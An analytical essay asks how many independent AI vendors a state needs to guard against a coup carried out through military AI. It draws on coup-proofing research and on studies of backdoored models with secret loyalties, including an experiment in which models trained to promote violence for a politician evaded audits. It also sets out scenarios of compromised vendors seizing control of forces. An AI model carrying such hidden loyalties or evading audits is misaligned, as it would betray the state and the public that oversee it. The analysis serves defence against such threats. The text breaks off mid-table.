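# How many independent AI vendors a balance of security forces needs

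## Why a state might buy military AI from several vendors

Armies and police forces have begun to use AI models for work that analysts, staff officers and drone pilots used to do. Mostly they buy these models from a few vendors, the companies that develop the most capable ones. How many vendors a state should have is partly an ordinary question of procurement, since a supplier can go out of business, fall behind its rivals or refuse a use it objects to. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) makes the usual military case that no commander would accept a single point of failure in a weapon system or a communications network, so defence leaders are right to spread their AI contracts as well. The War Department, which has signed agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks, gives much the same reason. It wants an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", as quoted in the Washington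 Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

A state might also buy from several vendors to guard against a seizure of power, in which a small group illegally takes or keeps control of the state by force or the threat of it, as in a coup. This reason is less ordinary, and it makes the number of vendors much harder to settle. If one company's models ran most of a country's armed machines, whoever controlled those models could turn the machines on the state. That might be the company's chief executive, an employee with the right access, a hacker, or a president who had persuaded the company to make its models obedient. Being able to switch suppliers within a year solves the procurement problem of vendor lock, but it does little against a coup, which can be over within a day. Protection depends on which systems are armed and running when the attempt begins.

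### What soldiers have contributed

A general who wants to take a capital needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) build their argument on this dependence in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study for the research organisation Forethought. They point out that even dictators rely on other people to fight, administer and work for them, which spreads power through a society whether or not its constitution does. They attribute the rarity of military coups in mature democracies to where soldiers' loyalty lies.

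In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and ordered soldiers and police to drag lawmakers out of the National Assembly. *Testing Democratic Resilience*, a post on the constitutional-law blog I-CONnect, reports that the troops carried out these orders half-heartedly and that some actively resisted. Lawmakers and citizens also helped stop Yoon by barricading the entrances, as the law and policy site Just Security stresses. The effects of the troops' reluctance and the barricades are hard to separate, because a crowd can hold a door only against troops who are unwilling to hurt it. Enough lawmakers got in to vote for an end to martial law within two and a half hours, and it ended about six hours after it began. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, and a criminal court convicted him in February 2026.

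Now suppose drones and robots had received the order. Davidson and colleagues argue that machines that fully replace soldiers could obey one person or a small group, who would then need nobody else's consent. Soldiers may refuse an illegal order even if nobody planned for it, but a machine will refuse only if its builders designed it to and nobody has since removed that safeguard.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe how US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, more than twice the tempo of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. That is heavy reliance on one vendor's model, but it is staff work, and a coup would still need people to storm the parliament. Davidson and colleagues are writing about AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025: systems that surpass top human experts at weapons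 development, strategy and hacking, and robots that can do a soldier's physical job. They expect armies to be cautious about fielding such machines, but they also expect rivalry between states to weaken that caution. This seems plausible in an arms race, but it is the least certain step in the argument. An army could also deliberately keep human soldiers as a check. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a rule that would bar fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leave any human insurrection to the human army.

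### Three ways to take control of the machines

A head of state could misuse military AI most directly through the chain of command. Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state who, during a tense standoff with a rival power, insists that new combat robots must obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict. In some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

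Machines could be better than soldiers at refusing unlawful orders, because developers can train them to refuse every time. Davidson and colleagues recommend this training and expect considerable public pressure for it, but they worry about hard cases. A model may have to act in a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what the law requires, and an unlawful martial-law decree can look lawful. The model may also know less about the situation than a soldier on the spot, and its controllers can feed it false news.

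Buying from several vendors does little on its own against this route, because if every vendor builds to the same specification, the commander can give every machine the same order and all of them will obey. Davidson and colleagues instead suggest putting different groups of weapons under different officers, or making large groups of weapons wait until several people have approved an order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. The Foundation for American Innovation also argues, in *Secret loyalties in government AI*, that the US executive branch has every reason to check whether models favour a company or a foreign power, but no such reason to check whether they favour the executive itself.

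Buying from several vendors matters more when a military AI system is secretly loyal to someone outside the state. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its official users. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely person to create one, and they describe how it could spread. In their scenario, the company's internal AI systems already do most of the research, and the executive has them make the next generation loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually an army buys a later system and puts it in charge of drones. Nobody in the army, and perhaps nobody else at the company, knows about the loyalty.

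In April 2025 they judged that deception of this kind was still basic and easy to discover. The first experiments since then are less reassuring. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to serve one particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, including through violence. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1 per cent when the researchers swapped in a different politician.

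Lamerton and Roger tried to detect the models' loyalty to a politician by questioning and prompting them, without looking at their inner workings. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditor did not know which politician the model served, even if the auditor knew what triggered the behaviour. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful technique, plain questioning, exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of attempts on one model and less often on the others. Reading the training data worked better. An AI monitor picked out the planted conversations even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, although its precision fell as their share shrank.

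These were small chat models with one narrow habit, very different from a drone fleet that could act on a secret loyalty at a chosen moment. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) treats it as an open question whether anyone can yet build the broader kind, in which a model works out for itself when and how to help whoever it is loyal to. It also warns that inspecting the training data, the one check that succeeded, is not sufficient, because hidden traits can pass through data that looks innocent. A ministry can inspect a vendor's training data only if the vendor hands it over.

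In the remaining route, someone with strong enough hacking tools takes over machines that the army has already deployed, even if the machines have no disloyalty built in. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a small group with exclusive access to the best AI could do this, since the systems that find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. If every unit runs one vendor's software, a single flaw may let the attacker into all of them. With several vendors, the attacker has to find several flaws, provided that the vendors' software really differs.

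The last two cases both involve a compromised vendor, whose deployed systems would serve a plotter because of the company's design, an insider's act or a break-in. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that the state may not be able to tell which vendor is compromised. It therefore has reason to arrange its forces so that knowing this matters less.

### The balance of production

Davidson and colleagues propose a "balance of production", in which several providers supply a country's autonomous military systems, so that one provider subverting its products would still be "insufficient to enable a coup". They propose it particularly as a measure against secret loyalties, alongside a hard-coded off-switch that people can operate remotely and that does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended.

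A state needs several independent AI projects to supply the models that pilot its weapons, and several to supply the models that help design them. If an army buys drones from four manufacturers but all four use the same company's model to fly them, the army has only one AI vendor. The dependence can also be harder to see. The four drones might run on different pilot models while one company's AI wrote the control software for all of them, and that AI could have left the same hidden instruction in each. An army therefore has to count its vendors at every step, and its protection depends on the smallest count. This also means that a single national AI project, which some Americans have called for on grounds of security, would make a balance between vendors impossible.

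When Davidson and colleagues propose the idea, they call for "multiple" providers without giving a number. They give a test instead, which depends on more than the number of contracts. An army with five vendors may fail it if one vendor runs 80 per cent of the armed drones, while an army with three equal vendors may pass if a third of the drones is too few to take the country. It is far from obvious that a third would be too few, since they note that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

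The vendors also have to be independent, meaning that the failure, capture or disloyalty of one does not make the same more likely in another. Two companies that rent the same data centre or train on the same poisoned data may give less protection than two independent ones.

### Separate forces and joint approval

"Buy from several vendors" can describe two quite different arrangements, and the number of vendors a state needs is not the same in both.

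In the arrangement of separate forces, each vendor's AI runs its own units. In a capital, for example, vendor A's models might pilot the drones around the parliament, vendor B's those around the president's office and the ministries, and vendor C's those at the airport and the broadcasting stations. If vendor A is compromised, the arrangement doesn't prevent its drones from closing the parliament, because they need nobody's permission to move. The drones of B and C can only respond afterwards, and the protection they provide depends on their strength, their speed and the orders they receive.

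Under joint approval, AI systems from several vendors must agree before a unit acts. Suppose an officer orders a missile strike on a city building where, according to the order, armed insurgents are hiding. Models from three vendors each check whether the officer has the authority, whether the evidence fits the target, and whether the law allows the strike. If the launcher fires only when all three approve, a compromised vendor cannot cause a strike by itself. But it can block every order, including those given during an invasion.

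If each vendor's models command separate forces, the number of vendors needed depends on how small a share of force must be before a vendor can no longer take power with it. Each added vendor makes every share smaller if the state divides its units evenly. If the vendors' models must instead approve strikes jointly, the number depends on the voting rule. Shares of force are then irrelevant, since a model may command no weapons and still have a vote. If two vendors must both agree, neither can start a strike alone, either can block every strike, and there is no third vote to break a tie.

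Davidson and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement in which AI systems from different projects monitor each other in high-stakes settings, limiting the damage that one disloyal project could do. They say the projects must have similar capabilities, a condition that probably applies to joint approval as well. A model that is far more capable than the others may be able to write an order that looks lawful to all of them. Adding weak vendors to the panel would not make such an order harder to write.

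### What "enough" could mean

People who say that a certain number of vendors is enough may have any of three things in mind.

A balance of security forces may mean that no vendor can win, so a compromised vendor acting alone would fail to take over the state. Two evenly matched forces might achieve this, but the result could be a stalemate in which the state stops working. For example, vendor A's drones might hold the parliament and vendor B's the ministries, with neither able to dislodge the other.

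A more demanding reading is that the other vendors' systems can overrule any rogue vendor's, either by defeating its units in the field or by outvoting its model before anything fires. The other systems then need more strength or more votes than the rogue. With two evenly matched vendors, neither has that advantage, so someone outside the pair, such as human troops or a human commander, would have to break the tie. The loyal vendors' systems must also act on the same side, which a plotter has a strong reason to prevent.

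A final reason to buy from several vendors is to keep legitimate defence working while one vendor is compromised, cut off or refusing orders. Measures that help prevent a coup can weaken that defence. If five vendors must all approve each strike, an illegitimate strike is very unlikely, but any one of them, or anyone who breaks into one, could disarm the country by withholding approval. Keeping forces separate does similar but milder harm, because drones that stay home to watch other drones can't defend the border. A state that fears invasion more than a coup might exempt its air defences from joint approval, but it would then have to trust whichever vendor runs them.

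## What rival guard units have done to coups

Long before AI, many rulers who feared their own armies built other armed forces to stand in the army's way. Political scientists call this counterbalancing, which means dividing a state's armed power among rival forces so that each can resist a coup by another. The rivals may be presidential guards, armed police, party militias or secret services. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist, told Hamilton College in a 2020 interview that these forces have to report to the government independently of the military chain of command. A guard regiment that takes its orders from the army's chief of staff therefore does not counterbalance the army.

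Nobody has yet attempted a coup in a state whose armed machines ran on several vendors' models. The closest evidence on whether dividing force stops coups, and how many parts it must be divided into, is the record of rival guard units.

### How a parallel army works

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, asked how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria had become so hard to overthrow. Syria had gone through fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who took power in November 1970, was still president when Quinlivan wrote. Quinlivan defines coup-proofing as the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup, and finds the same five in all three countries. The ruler gives the critical posts to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of his sect. He builds an army parallel to the regular one. He runs several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watch the military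 and one another and report to the top through separate channels. He trains the regular officers well, and he funds all of these measures.

The parallel army can be smaller than the regular army and doesn't have to be able to win a civil war, but it has to be close to the few places that a coup must take and strong enough there to fight whatever disloyal troops turn up. Quinlivan adds that it should have the same heavy weapons as regular units, because officers planning a coup will otherwise ignore it, and that its soldiers must believe they can face the army. Saudi Arabia, for example, stationed its regular army in military cities near the frontiers and placed garrisons of the National Guard, which recruits from tribes loyal to the royal family, between the army and the capital.

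Quinlivan argues that training regular officers well helps prevent coups, because skilled officers know how much force an operation takes. If they may have to defeat a parallel army, they will want several times its strength, so they must bring more units into the plot. Every extra unit adds messages between conspirators, any of which can give them away. The parallel army therefore protects the government partly by making a plot harder to hide, as well as by its ability to fight.

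In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, then the Iraqi regime's only security chief, nearly took power despite poor organisation and little political support. The regime learnt the value of having several security agencies and created more of them. Quinlivan likens this to a market with "multiple sellers of 'security services' and a single demanding buyer", in which competition keeps the sellers loyal and busy.

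A counterweight can also become a threat to the regime. Iraq's Republican Guard had about one brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980, and it recruited heavily from Saddam Hussein's home town. It grew to 28 brigades after 1987 because Iraq needed it at the front, and that was too many to fill from his home town. After the Gulf War, Saddam formed a Special Republican Guard, whose job included protecting the regime from the Republican Guard.

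### Damascus, 1984

In Syria, one of the guard forces became a threat. Asad had put his brother Rifaat in command of the Defence Companies, the first of the parallel forces he created to protect the regime. By 1982 the Defence Companies had four brigades and first claim on the newest tanks. Late in 1983 Asad fell seriously ill and began to suspect that Rifaat, who commanded the largest group of forces in Damascus, wanted to succeed him.

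Quinlivan reports that Asad concentrated the Special Forces, the Republican Guard, and part of an armoured division called the army's "anti-coup" division against his brother Rifaat. The first of these forces deployed in Damascus on the night of 26 February 1984. On 30 March Rifaat ordered his own brigades into the city in force. The standoff ended only when the brothers met and Rifaat accepted Asad's authority. Asad later sent him abroad and reduced Rifaat's Defence Companies to a single regular division.

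The strongest of the four forces in the city didn't get its way, because the other three combined against it. But for nearly five weeks they only blocked it. The end of the standoff depended a good deal on factors other than the number of brigades on each side. Religious leaders of one Alawite community reportedly told their followers to leave the Defence Companies, which weakened Rifaat from within. Asad had also recovered enough to bring the loyal forces together and face his brother in person. If he had died that winter, it is hard to see who would have united the other three.

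### What De Bruin found

Asad's regime survived, and so did the other two that Quinlivan studied. De Bruin points out in *6+1 Questions*, a 2021 interview, that many earlier studies looked only at rulers who divided their forces and stayed in office, so nobody could tell whether the division had kept them there. She also included rulers who divided their forces and lost office. She built her dataset from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news reports and other sources. De Bruin (2021) describes it as covering 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. It records who commands each force, how it recruits and arms its members, and where it deploys them.

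De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data of this kind with sixteen case studies and found that coups against counterbalanced rulers are less likely to succeed. Her 2019 Good Authority article, *Trump wants Venezuela's military to remove its president*, reports that plotters fail almost twice as often against regimes with at least three security forces as against those with more consolidated security sectors. For example, failure rates of 75 per cent against divided regimes and 40 per cent against consolidated ones would fit this finding. This is a plain comparison of rates, however, and regimes with many guard forces differ from others in many other ways. Army strength doesn't seem to explain the difference, since De Bruin found only weak correlations between military strength and either counterbalancing or coup success, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*,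 The Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book.

But she also found that counterbalancing is not associated with fewer coup attempts, and that creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. She attributes this to officers' resentment of a new institution that competes with them for money and recruits. The kind of force seems to matter. The Strategy Bridge reports that new militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt, while new presidential guards and militarised police forces had no statistically significant effect. In her case studies, Ghana created a presidential guard in the 1960s and Mali a popular militia, and both fared worse than Sierra Leone and Cuba, which created paramilitary police.

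De Bruin concedes she can't rule out that rulers who already expect a coup both create new forces and suffer more attempts. If that fully explains the pattern, new forces don't provoke coup attempts. Even if they do provoke some, the ruler may still be safer overall. With the illustrative failure rates above, a coup succeeds 60 per cent of the time against a consolidated regime and 25 per cent against a divided one, so attempts would have to become about 2.4 times as frequent before the ruler was more likely to fall.

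Coup attempts rarely lead to civil war, but De Bruin finds that an armed counterweight makes this more likely. She contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with its 1965 coup, which grew into a civil war. She concludes that dividing the security forces makes a successful coup less likely but may leave a regime less secure overall.

### Why guards resist

Rival guards could defeat a coup by making it hard to organise or by fighting back. It could be hard to organise because the commanders of separate forces seldom meet, and plotters can't sound them out without arousing suspicion. In twelve failed coups and four successful ones, De Bruin found the threat of resistance much more prominent than coordination problems.

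De Bruin attributes the resistance to self-interest. Officers who have just taken power have strong reason to disband a rival guard or put it under army command, since the ousted ruler might use it to return. They can promise the guards safety, but the guards have little reason to believe them. She argues that even guards with no loyalty to the ruler therefore have an incentive to resist. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing*, credits forces outside the army, the interior ministry's troops and the gendarmerie, with a major part in defeating a coup attempt in Gabon in 2019.

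In Burkina Faso in September 2015, it was a guard unit that staged the coup and the regular army that ended it. The Regiment of Presidential Security, an elite force of about 1,300 men, had protected President Blaise Compaoré, whom a popular uprising drove out in October 2014. In mid-September 2015 a reform commission recommended dissolving the regiment. Within days its soldiers detained the interim president, Michel Kafando, and announced a new government under General Gilbert Diendéré, an old ally of Compaoré. Crowds protested, West African leaders tried to mediate, and army units drove into the capital from the provinces. The two forces reached an agreement without a battle, Kafando returned to office about a week after his arrest, and his government dissolved the regiment.

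The army's arrival probably decided the outcome, though its contribution is hard to separate from that of the crowds and the mediators. The regiment's motive fits De Bruin's account very well, since it expected to be disbanded and used its weapons to prevent that. A guard that fights a junta because it expects to be disbanded will also fight an elected government that wants to disband it.

### Whether a third force adds anything

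Other researchers have reached different answers on whether counterbalancing works. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, used global data for 1961 to 2000 and a statistical model that estimates the chance of an attempt together with its chance of success, because only attempted coups can succeed or fail. He concluded that counterbalancing is effective, but Jin's summary of his results shows that the finding depends on the measure used. The number of effective ground combat organisations had no significant relation to coup attempts or their outcomes, whereas the presence of paramilitary forces reduced both the number of attempts and their success rate.

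Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, come closest to addressing how many forces are enough. They argue that dividing the military lowers the risk of a coup up to about two equally strong organisations, after which the risk may rise again. Data for 1975 to 1999 supported this U-shaped curve for coup attempts but not for whether attempts succeeded. De Bruin, by contrast, finds an effect on success but none on attempts.

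Part of the disagreement comes from how they count. De Bruin counts separate forces. The phrase "equally strong" belongs to a different measure, the effective number, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares and so gives small forces little weight. By Quinlivan's figures, Iraq had four organisations in 1998: 18 regular divisions, six Republican Guard divisions, four Special Republican Guard brigades and two special forces brigades. But if three brigades equal a division, the effective number is only about 1.9, almost exactly where Böhmelt and Pilster find the lowest risk. Their result therefore gives no reason to stop at two vendors, since a state with four AI vendors of very unequal size could still be near the bottom of their curve.

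A count by strength will also miss much of what a small palace guard does. Matthews (2025) examined 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters who capture the leader are significantly more likely to succeed. Capture was substantially less likely where an independent presidential guard stood near the leader. Such a guard may be a tiny fraction of a country's armed strength, which could explain why Powell found an effect for paramilitary forces but none for ground armies, and why Böhmelt and Pilster found no effect on coup outcomes.

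Rival guards can affect both whether officers attempt a coup and whether it succeeds. Skilled officers who count the units they would need may give up before anyone hears of the plan, and guards who shoot back can make an attempt fail. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that in the Middle East and North Africa, the best protection depended on whether senior or lower-ranking combat officers led the coup. Counterbalancing is designed to make coordination harder, and a captain who acts with his own company has less to coordinate. Jin describes counterbalancing as an obstacle mainly for high-ranking officers trying to organise a coup face to face.

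Some scholars doubt that coup-proofing achieves much. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the same region from 1950 to 2013, argues that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and keeps rulers in power longer, but that the underlying risk of a coup stays high throughout their rule. In a review of De Bruin's book, Gutmann agrees with her that counterbalancing does little to prevent coup attempts, but asks whether her result on the success of attempts would hold under a different measure. The concern is reasonable, since Böhmelt and Pilster did not find that result with their measure.

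Rulers also seldom rely on guards alone. Jin treats coup-proofing as a single hidden quantity and estimates it for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005 from several signs, including the number of security forces, civilians in cabinet posts, purges of officers and cuts in military spending. If rulers adopt these measures together, researchers who look only at guards may credit the guards with the effect of the purges.

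None of these results isolates the effect of adding a third force to a second. De Bruin compares regimes with three or more forces to regimes with fewer, so the near-doubling could come from having two forces instead of one, from having three instead of two, or from something else that rulers with many guards have in common. Böhmelt and Pilster estimate a curve with a turning point, but few states have ever kept three ground armies of equal strength, so the part of the curve beyond that point probably rests on little evidence. The coup record supports having at least one force, in the right place, that the plotters don't control, but it provides very little evidence on whether a state should have three such forces or five.

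### What carries over to AI vendors

De Bruin says in *6+1 Questions* that her book covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. It leaves out self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes more power. A president who orders every vendor's drones to close the parliament is attempting a self-coup. The evidence on guard units is instead relevant to cases where one vendor's machines move against a government that wants to stop them. Even then, the plotter may be a chief executive or a hacker rather than a general.

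The lesson about placement should apply best to AI vendors. A drone guarding a parliament can block the entrance regardless of who built it, and anyone seizing the building has to get through the entrance. A vendor that supplies 5 per cent of a country's armed drones might do more to stop a coup than one that supplies 30 per cent, if the 5 per cent guard the parliament and the president. A simple precaution would be to keep the vendor that supplies most of the army from also supplying the machines that guard the leadership. Those machines would need abilities comparable to the army's, just as Quinlivan's parallel army needs the same heavy weapons as the regular one. They would add little if a rival vendor's AI could outmanoeuvre or hack them in minutes.

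Using separate vendors does not guarantee separate command. De Bruin would not count three companies' fleets under one headquarters as counterbalancing, though using three vendors could still hinder a compromised one, since it would control only its own fleet.

Rulers have always been short of loyal soldiers, and machines change this constraint more than any other. Quinlivan calculates that a community needs more than 70,000 people to supply the 10,000 lower-ranking troops of one division, even if every man aged 20 to 39 serves. The Alawites, about 12 per cent of Syrians, could have provided at most 13.7 men of that age for every 1,000 inhabitants of Syria, while keeping order by force may take about 20. Rulers therefore had to bring in outsiders, as Saddam did with the Republican Guard, and outsiders may refuse orders. If somebody could build a secret loyalty into a fleet of machines, this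 limit would disappear.

Dividing a drone fleet between vendors can also make a coup harder to keep secret. Quinlivan's officers risk exposure with every unit they recruit, whereas someone who controls vendor A's models needs no recruits unless A's drones are too few. If they are, the plotter needs help from inside vendor B or from B's commanders, and asking for it risks exposure. This is a good reason to divide the fleet even if B's machines would lose a fight.

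The motive to resist a coup is the hardest part of a rival guard unit to reproduce with drones. Guards fight because they expect to lose their posts under a new regime. A drone has no post to lose, though someone connected with it might.

If vendor A's chief executive took power, vendor B could expect to lose its contracts and perhaps its independence, much as a guard regiment expects a junta to disband it. But B's interest in stopping the coup matters only if B can act on it within hours. Once the army has B's drones, B can direct them only through remote access it has kept, which it could also use for a coup of its own. B's self-interest is safer to rely on before a coup, because a vendor that exposes a hidden loyalty in a competitor's model stands to win the competitor's contracts. The rivalry Quinlivan saw among security agencies might therefore work among companies too, provided the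 state lets them inspect one another's systems and checks their accusations.

B's employees could lose their jobs and liberties in a coup, and some of them could raise an alarm or cut off a compromised service. But they are unlikely to be near the parliament when the drones arrive, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to take over much of the work that would let staff notice something wrong.

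The officers who command B's units are the closest parallel to De Bruin's guards. She argues that security forces develop their own organisational interests over time, so it would matter whether these officers spent their careers in a unit with its own budget and traditions. They will have little to defend if the ministry rotates them among the fleets, or runs every fleet from one control room with a handful of staff. An army that wanted its officers to have an interest in defending their unit would have to keep more people in its automated units than the fighting required.

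That leaves a rule that the developers train into the machines. Unlike self-interest, such a rule gives a plotter nothing to bribe or frighten, and it doesn't weaken when the coup seems to be winning. But the rule most often proposed, refusing illegal orders, is not enough for a counterweight. Quinlivan notes that a regime can survive a passive army but may fall if its security services fail to act. If vendor A's drones surround the parliament and those of B and C merely refuse to join in, the parliament stays closed. Refusal is enough when A needs the others' help or approval. Otherwise B's drones must confront A's. A rule that told them to do so on their own judgement would let armed machines start a battle whenever they concluded that a coup was under way, and false news could lead them to that conclusion. It is safer for them to wait for a human order, but A's drones may have just captured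 the leader entitled to give it, so the law would have to name several people in different places who could give it instead.

Developers could in principle give the machines something like a guard's concern for its own continued service. Burkina Faso is a good reason not to. A fleet that resisted a coup because the new rulers would scrap it might also resist a parliament that voted to replace it with a newer model.

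De Bruin's finding about new forces may also apply to drones, but for a different reason. Drones don't resent a rival's budget, though human officers may. But a plotter who controls the only vendor's machines has a reason to act if he learns that a second vendor's will arrive next year. The state can reduce this risk by buying from two vendors from the start, or by keeping human troops around the government until the second fleet is in place.

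## How much force a seizure takes, and what follows for the count

The coup record gives little help in choosing between three vendors and five. A short calculation helps more, but it requires an estimate of the seizure threshold, which is the share of all armed force that is enough to take power, given how the remaining forces respond. The threshold is hard to estimate, and people who disagree about the number of vendors may actually be disagreeing about the threshold.

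### The basic count

Suppose n vendors each run an equal part of a country's armed machines as separate forces, and m of them are compromised and serve the same plotter. The plotter then controls a share m/n of the force. If q is the seizure threshold, the state is safe when m/n is below q, or equivalently when n is greater than m/q.

If a plotter needs half of all force (q = 1/2), the state needs three vendors against one compromised vendor and five against two. If a tenth of all force is enough, those numbers rise to eleven and twenty-one. The formula treats two evenly matched vendors as unsafe, although the result might be a deadlock instead of a seizure.

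A state needs fewer vendors when some of its troops are human. If machines make up only half of its armed force, each of n equal vendors holds 1/(2n) of the total. Where a tenth of the force is enough to seize power, the state then needs six vendors to withstand one compromised vendor, rather than the eleven it would need with an all-machine force.

### Unequal shares

Vendors rarely hold equal shares, so a plain count of contracts misleads. For armies, political scientists address this problem with the effective number, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Laakso and Taagepera devised the method in 1979 to count political parties. *Do Democracies Engage Less in Coup-Proofing?* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2012) applies it to every military or paramilitary organisation that can fight on the ground, measuring each by its personnel, including active reserves.

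The effective number is 1 if a single organisation has all the soldiers, and it equals the number of organisations if all are the same size. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster used the measure for 145 states between 1976 and 2005 in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*. Country averages ranged from 1 to about 3, so even heavily counterbalanced states had few forces of comparable size.

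The measure can help identify a dominant AI vendor in some cases but not in others. If three vendors hold 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the force, the squares of their shares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54, and the effective number is 1/0.54, or 1.85. If one vendor holds 52 per cent and four others hold 12 per cent each, the effective number is 3.05, slightly more than for three equal vendors, even though the largest vendor could outgun the other four combined.

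The effective number summarises all the shares, but a coup by one vendor depends on the largest. That share can be as high as one divided by the square root of the effective number. A ministry relying on the effective number alone would need a value above 4 to be sure that no vendor holds half the force, and above 100 to be sure that none holds a tenth. Comparing the largest share directly with the threshold is simpler, and a ministry that fears two compromised vendors can use the sum of the two largest. Shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent pass the one-vendor test at a threshold of one half, though their effective number is only 2.90.

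### Why a small share can be enough

Time's *How to Seize a Country*, an article about Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups, reports that 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 (5 per cent) overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana and hardly fired a shot. In South Korea, 3,500 men from an army of 600,000 (about 0.6 per cent) put General Park Chung Hee in power. If these shares were the thresholds, the formula would require 21 vendors in Ghana and 172 in South Korea.

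Luttwak's examples probably understate the thresholds, because they are coups that worked, and other plotters with equally few men have failed. The comparison with the whole army is also a little unfair, because troops on a distant border don't count for much in a coup, which Time puts at about 13 hours on average from launch. The more relevant figure is the plotters' share of the force that can reach the capital in time. Still, the plotters in Ghana and South Korea didn't have to defeat the rest of the army, because most of it never fought.

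In *Seizing power*, Naunihal Singh tries to explain why, using 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and some 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, rather than as a battle that the stronger side wins or an election in which officers support the side they agree with. Officers want to be on the winning side, and they don't want to fight their own army. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he says that the Spanish Civil War, which began with a coup that neither succeeded nor collapsed, still haunts military officers.

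An example with invented numbers shows how little an officer's own politics may count. Suppose she slightly prefers the government. Being on the winning side is worth 3 to her if the government wins and 2 if the plotters win, and being on the losing side is worth −10 either way. If she thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, backing the government is worth 3(1 − p) − 10p, and backing the plotters is worth 2p − 10(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.52. With no political preference, she would switch at 0.50. So she will join a coup she dislikes once she thinks it slightly more likely than not to succeed, and the coup will succeed if enough officers think the same.

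Plotters therefore try to change what officers expect one another to do. They take the radio station and announce that the generals are with them, and they seize a few famous buildings to make the announcement believable. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book in which the plotters gather the senior commanders and tell them that everyone present has already agreed to the coup. Nobody objects, so each commander concludes that the others have agreed. Davidson argues that a tenth of an army can win this way even if two thirds of it would rather keep the old government, because it is dangerous for members of that majority to find out how many others share their view.

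The theory also accounts for some coups in which the stronger side lost. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters had the top commanders on their side and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that many soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters began to doubt that their own troops would obey, called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup failed.

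Singh's figures on rank also fit his account, though less decisively. As cited in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup*, almost 70 per cent of coups from the top of the military succeeded, against just over 40 per cent of those from the middle and under 30 per cent of those from the bottom. Singh attributes this to generals finding it easier to convince others that the matter is settled. In *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, Sutton (2016) points out that generals may simply command more force. He also notes that the theory assumes both sides care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own beliefs.

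That assumption sometimes fails. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the messages, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and adds one from Japan. In February 1936 young officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were leaning towards them until the emperor, whom most soldiers would not defy, ordered the army to put the revolt down. In Turkey in 2016 the plotters captured a television station, as the theory would recommend, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

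These cases weaken Singh's claim that ideology hardly matters, but they do little damage to the idea that officers watch one another for signs of who will win. Every officer can infer from an emperor's order what the others are likely to do. King Juan Carlos of Spain gave a similar signal in 1981, when he appeared on television in uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh says in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the broadcast defeated it. The threshold for a successful seizure may have moved a lot within a few minutes that night, without anyone gaining or losing a soldier.

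### Whether the other fleets resist

A country with automated forces still has this problem, because it must give its machines a rule for what to do when another vendor's machines surround the parliament. A natural rule is to do nothing until the situation is clear. Davidson says on AXRP that a plotter would need only 10 per cent of the systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90 per cent "defer to inaction" in a constitutional crisis.

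To estimate roughly how this rule affects the threshold, assume that the side with more machines wins, and let r be the fraction of the remaining force that resists. A plotter with a share s of all force faces r(1 − s) and wins if s is larger, so the threshold is r/(1 + r). It is one half if everyone else resists, and one tenth if only one in nine does.

| Fraction of the remaining force that resists | Seizure threshold | Vendors needed against one compromised vendor | Vendors needed against two |
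|---|---|---|---|
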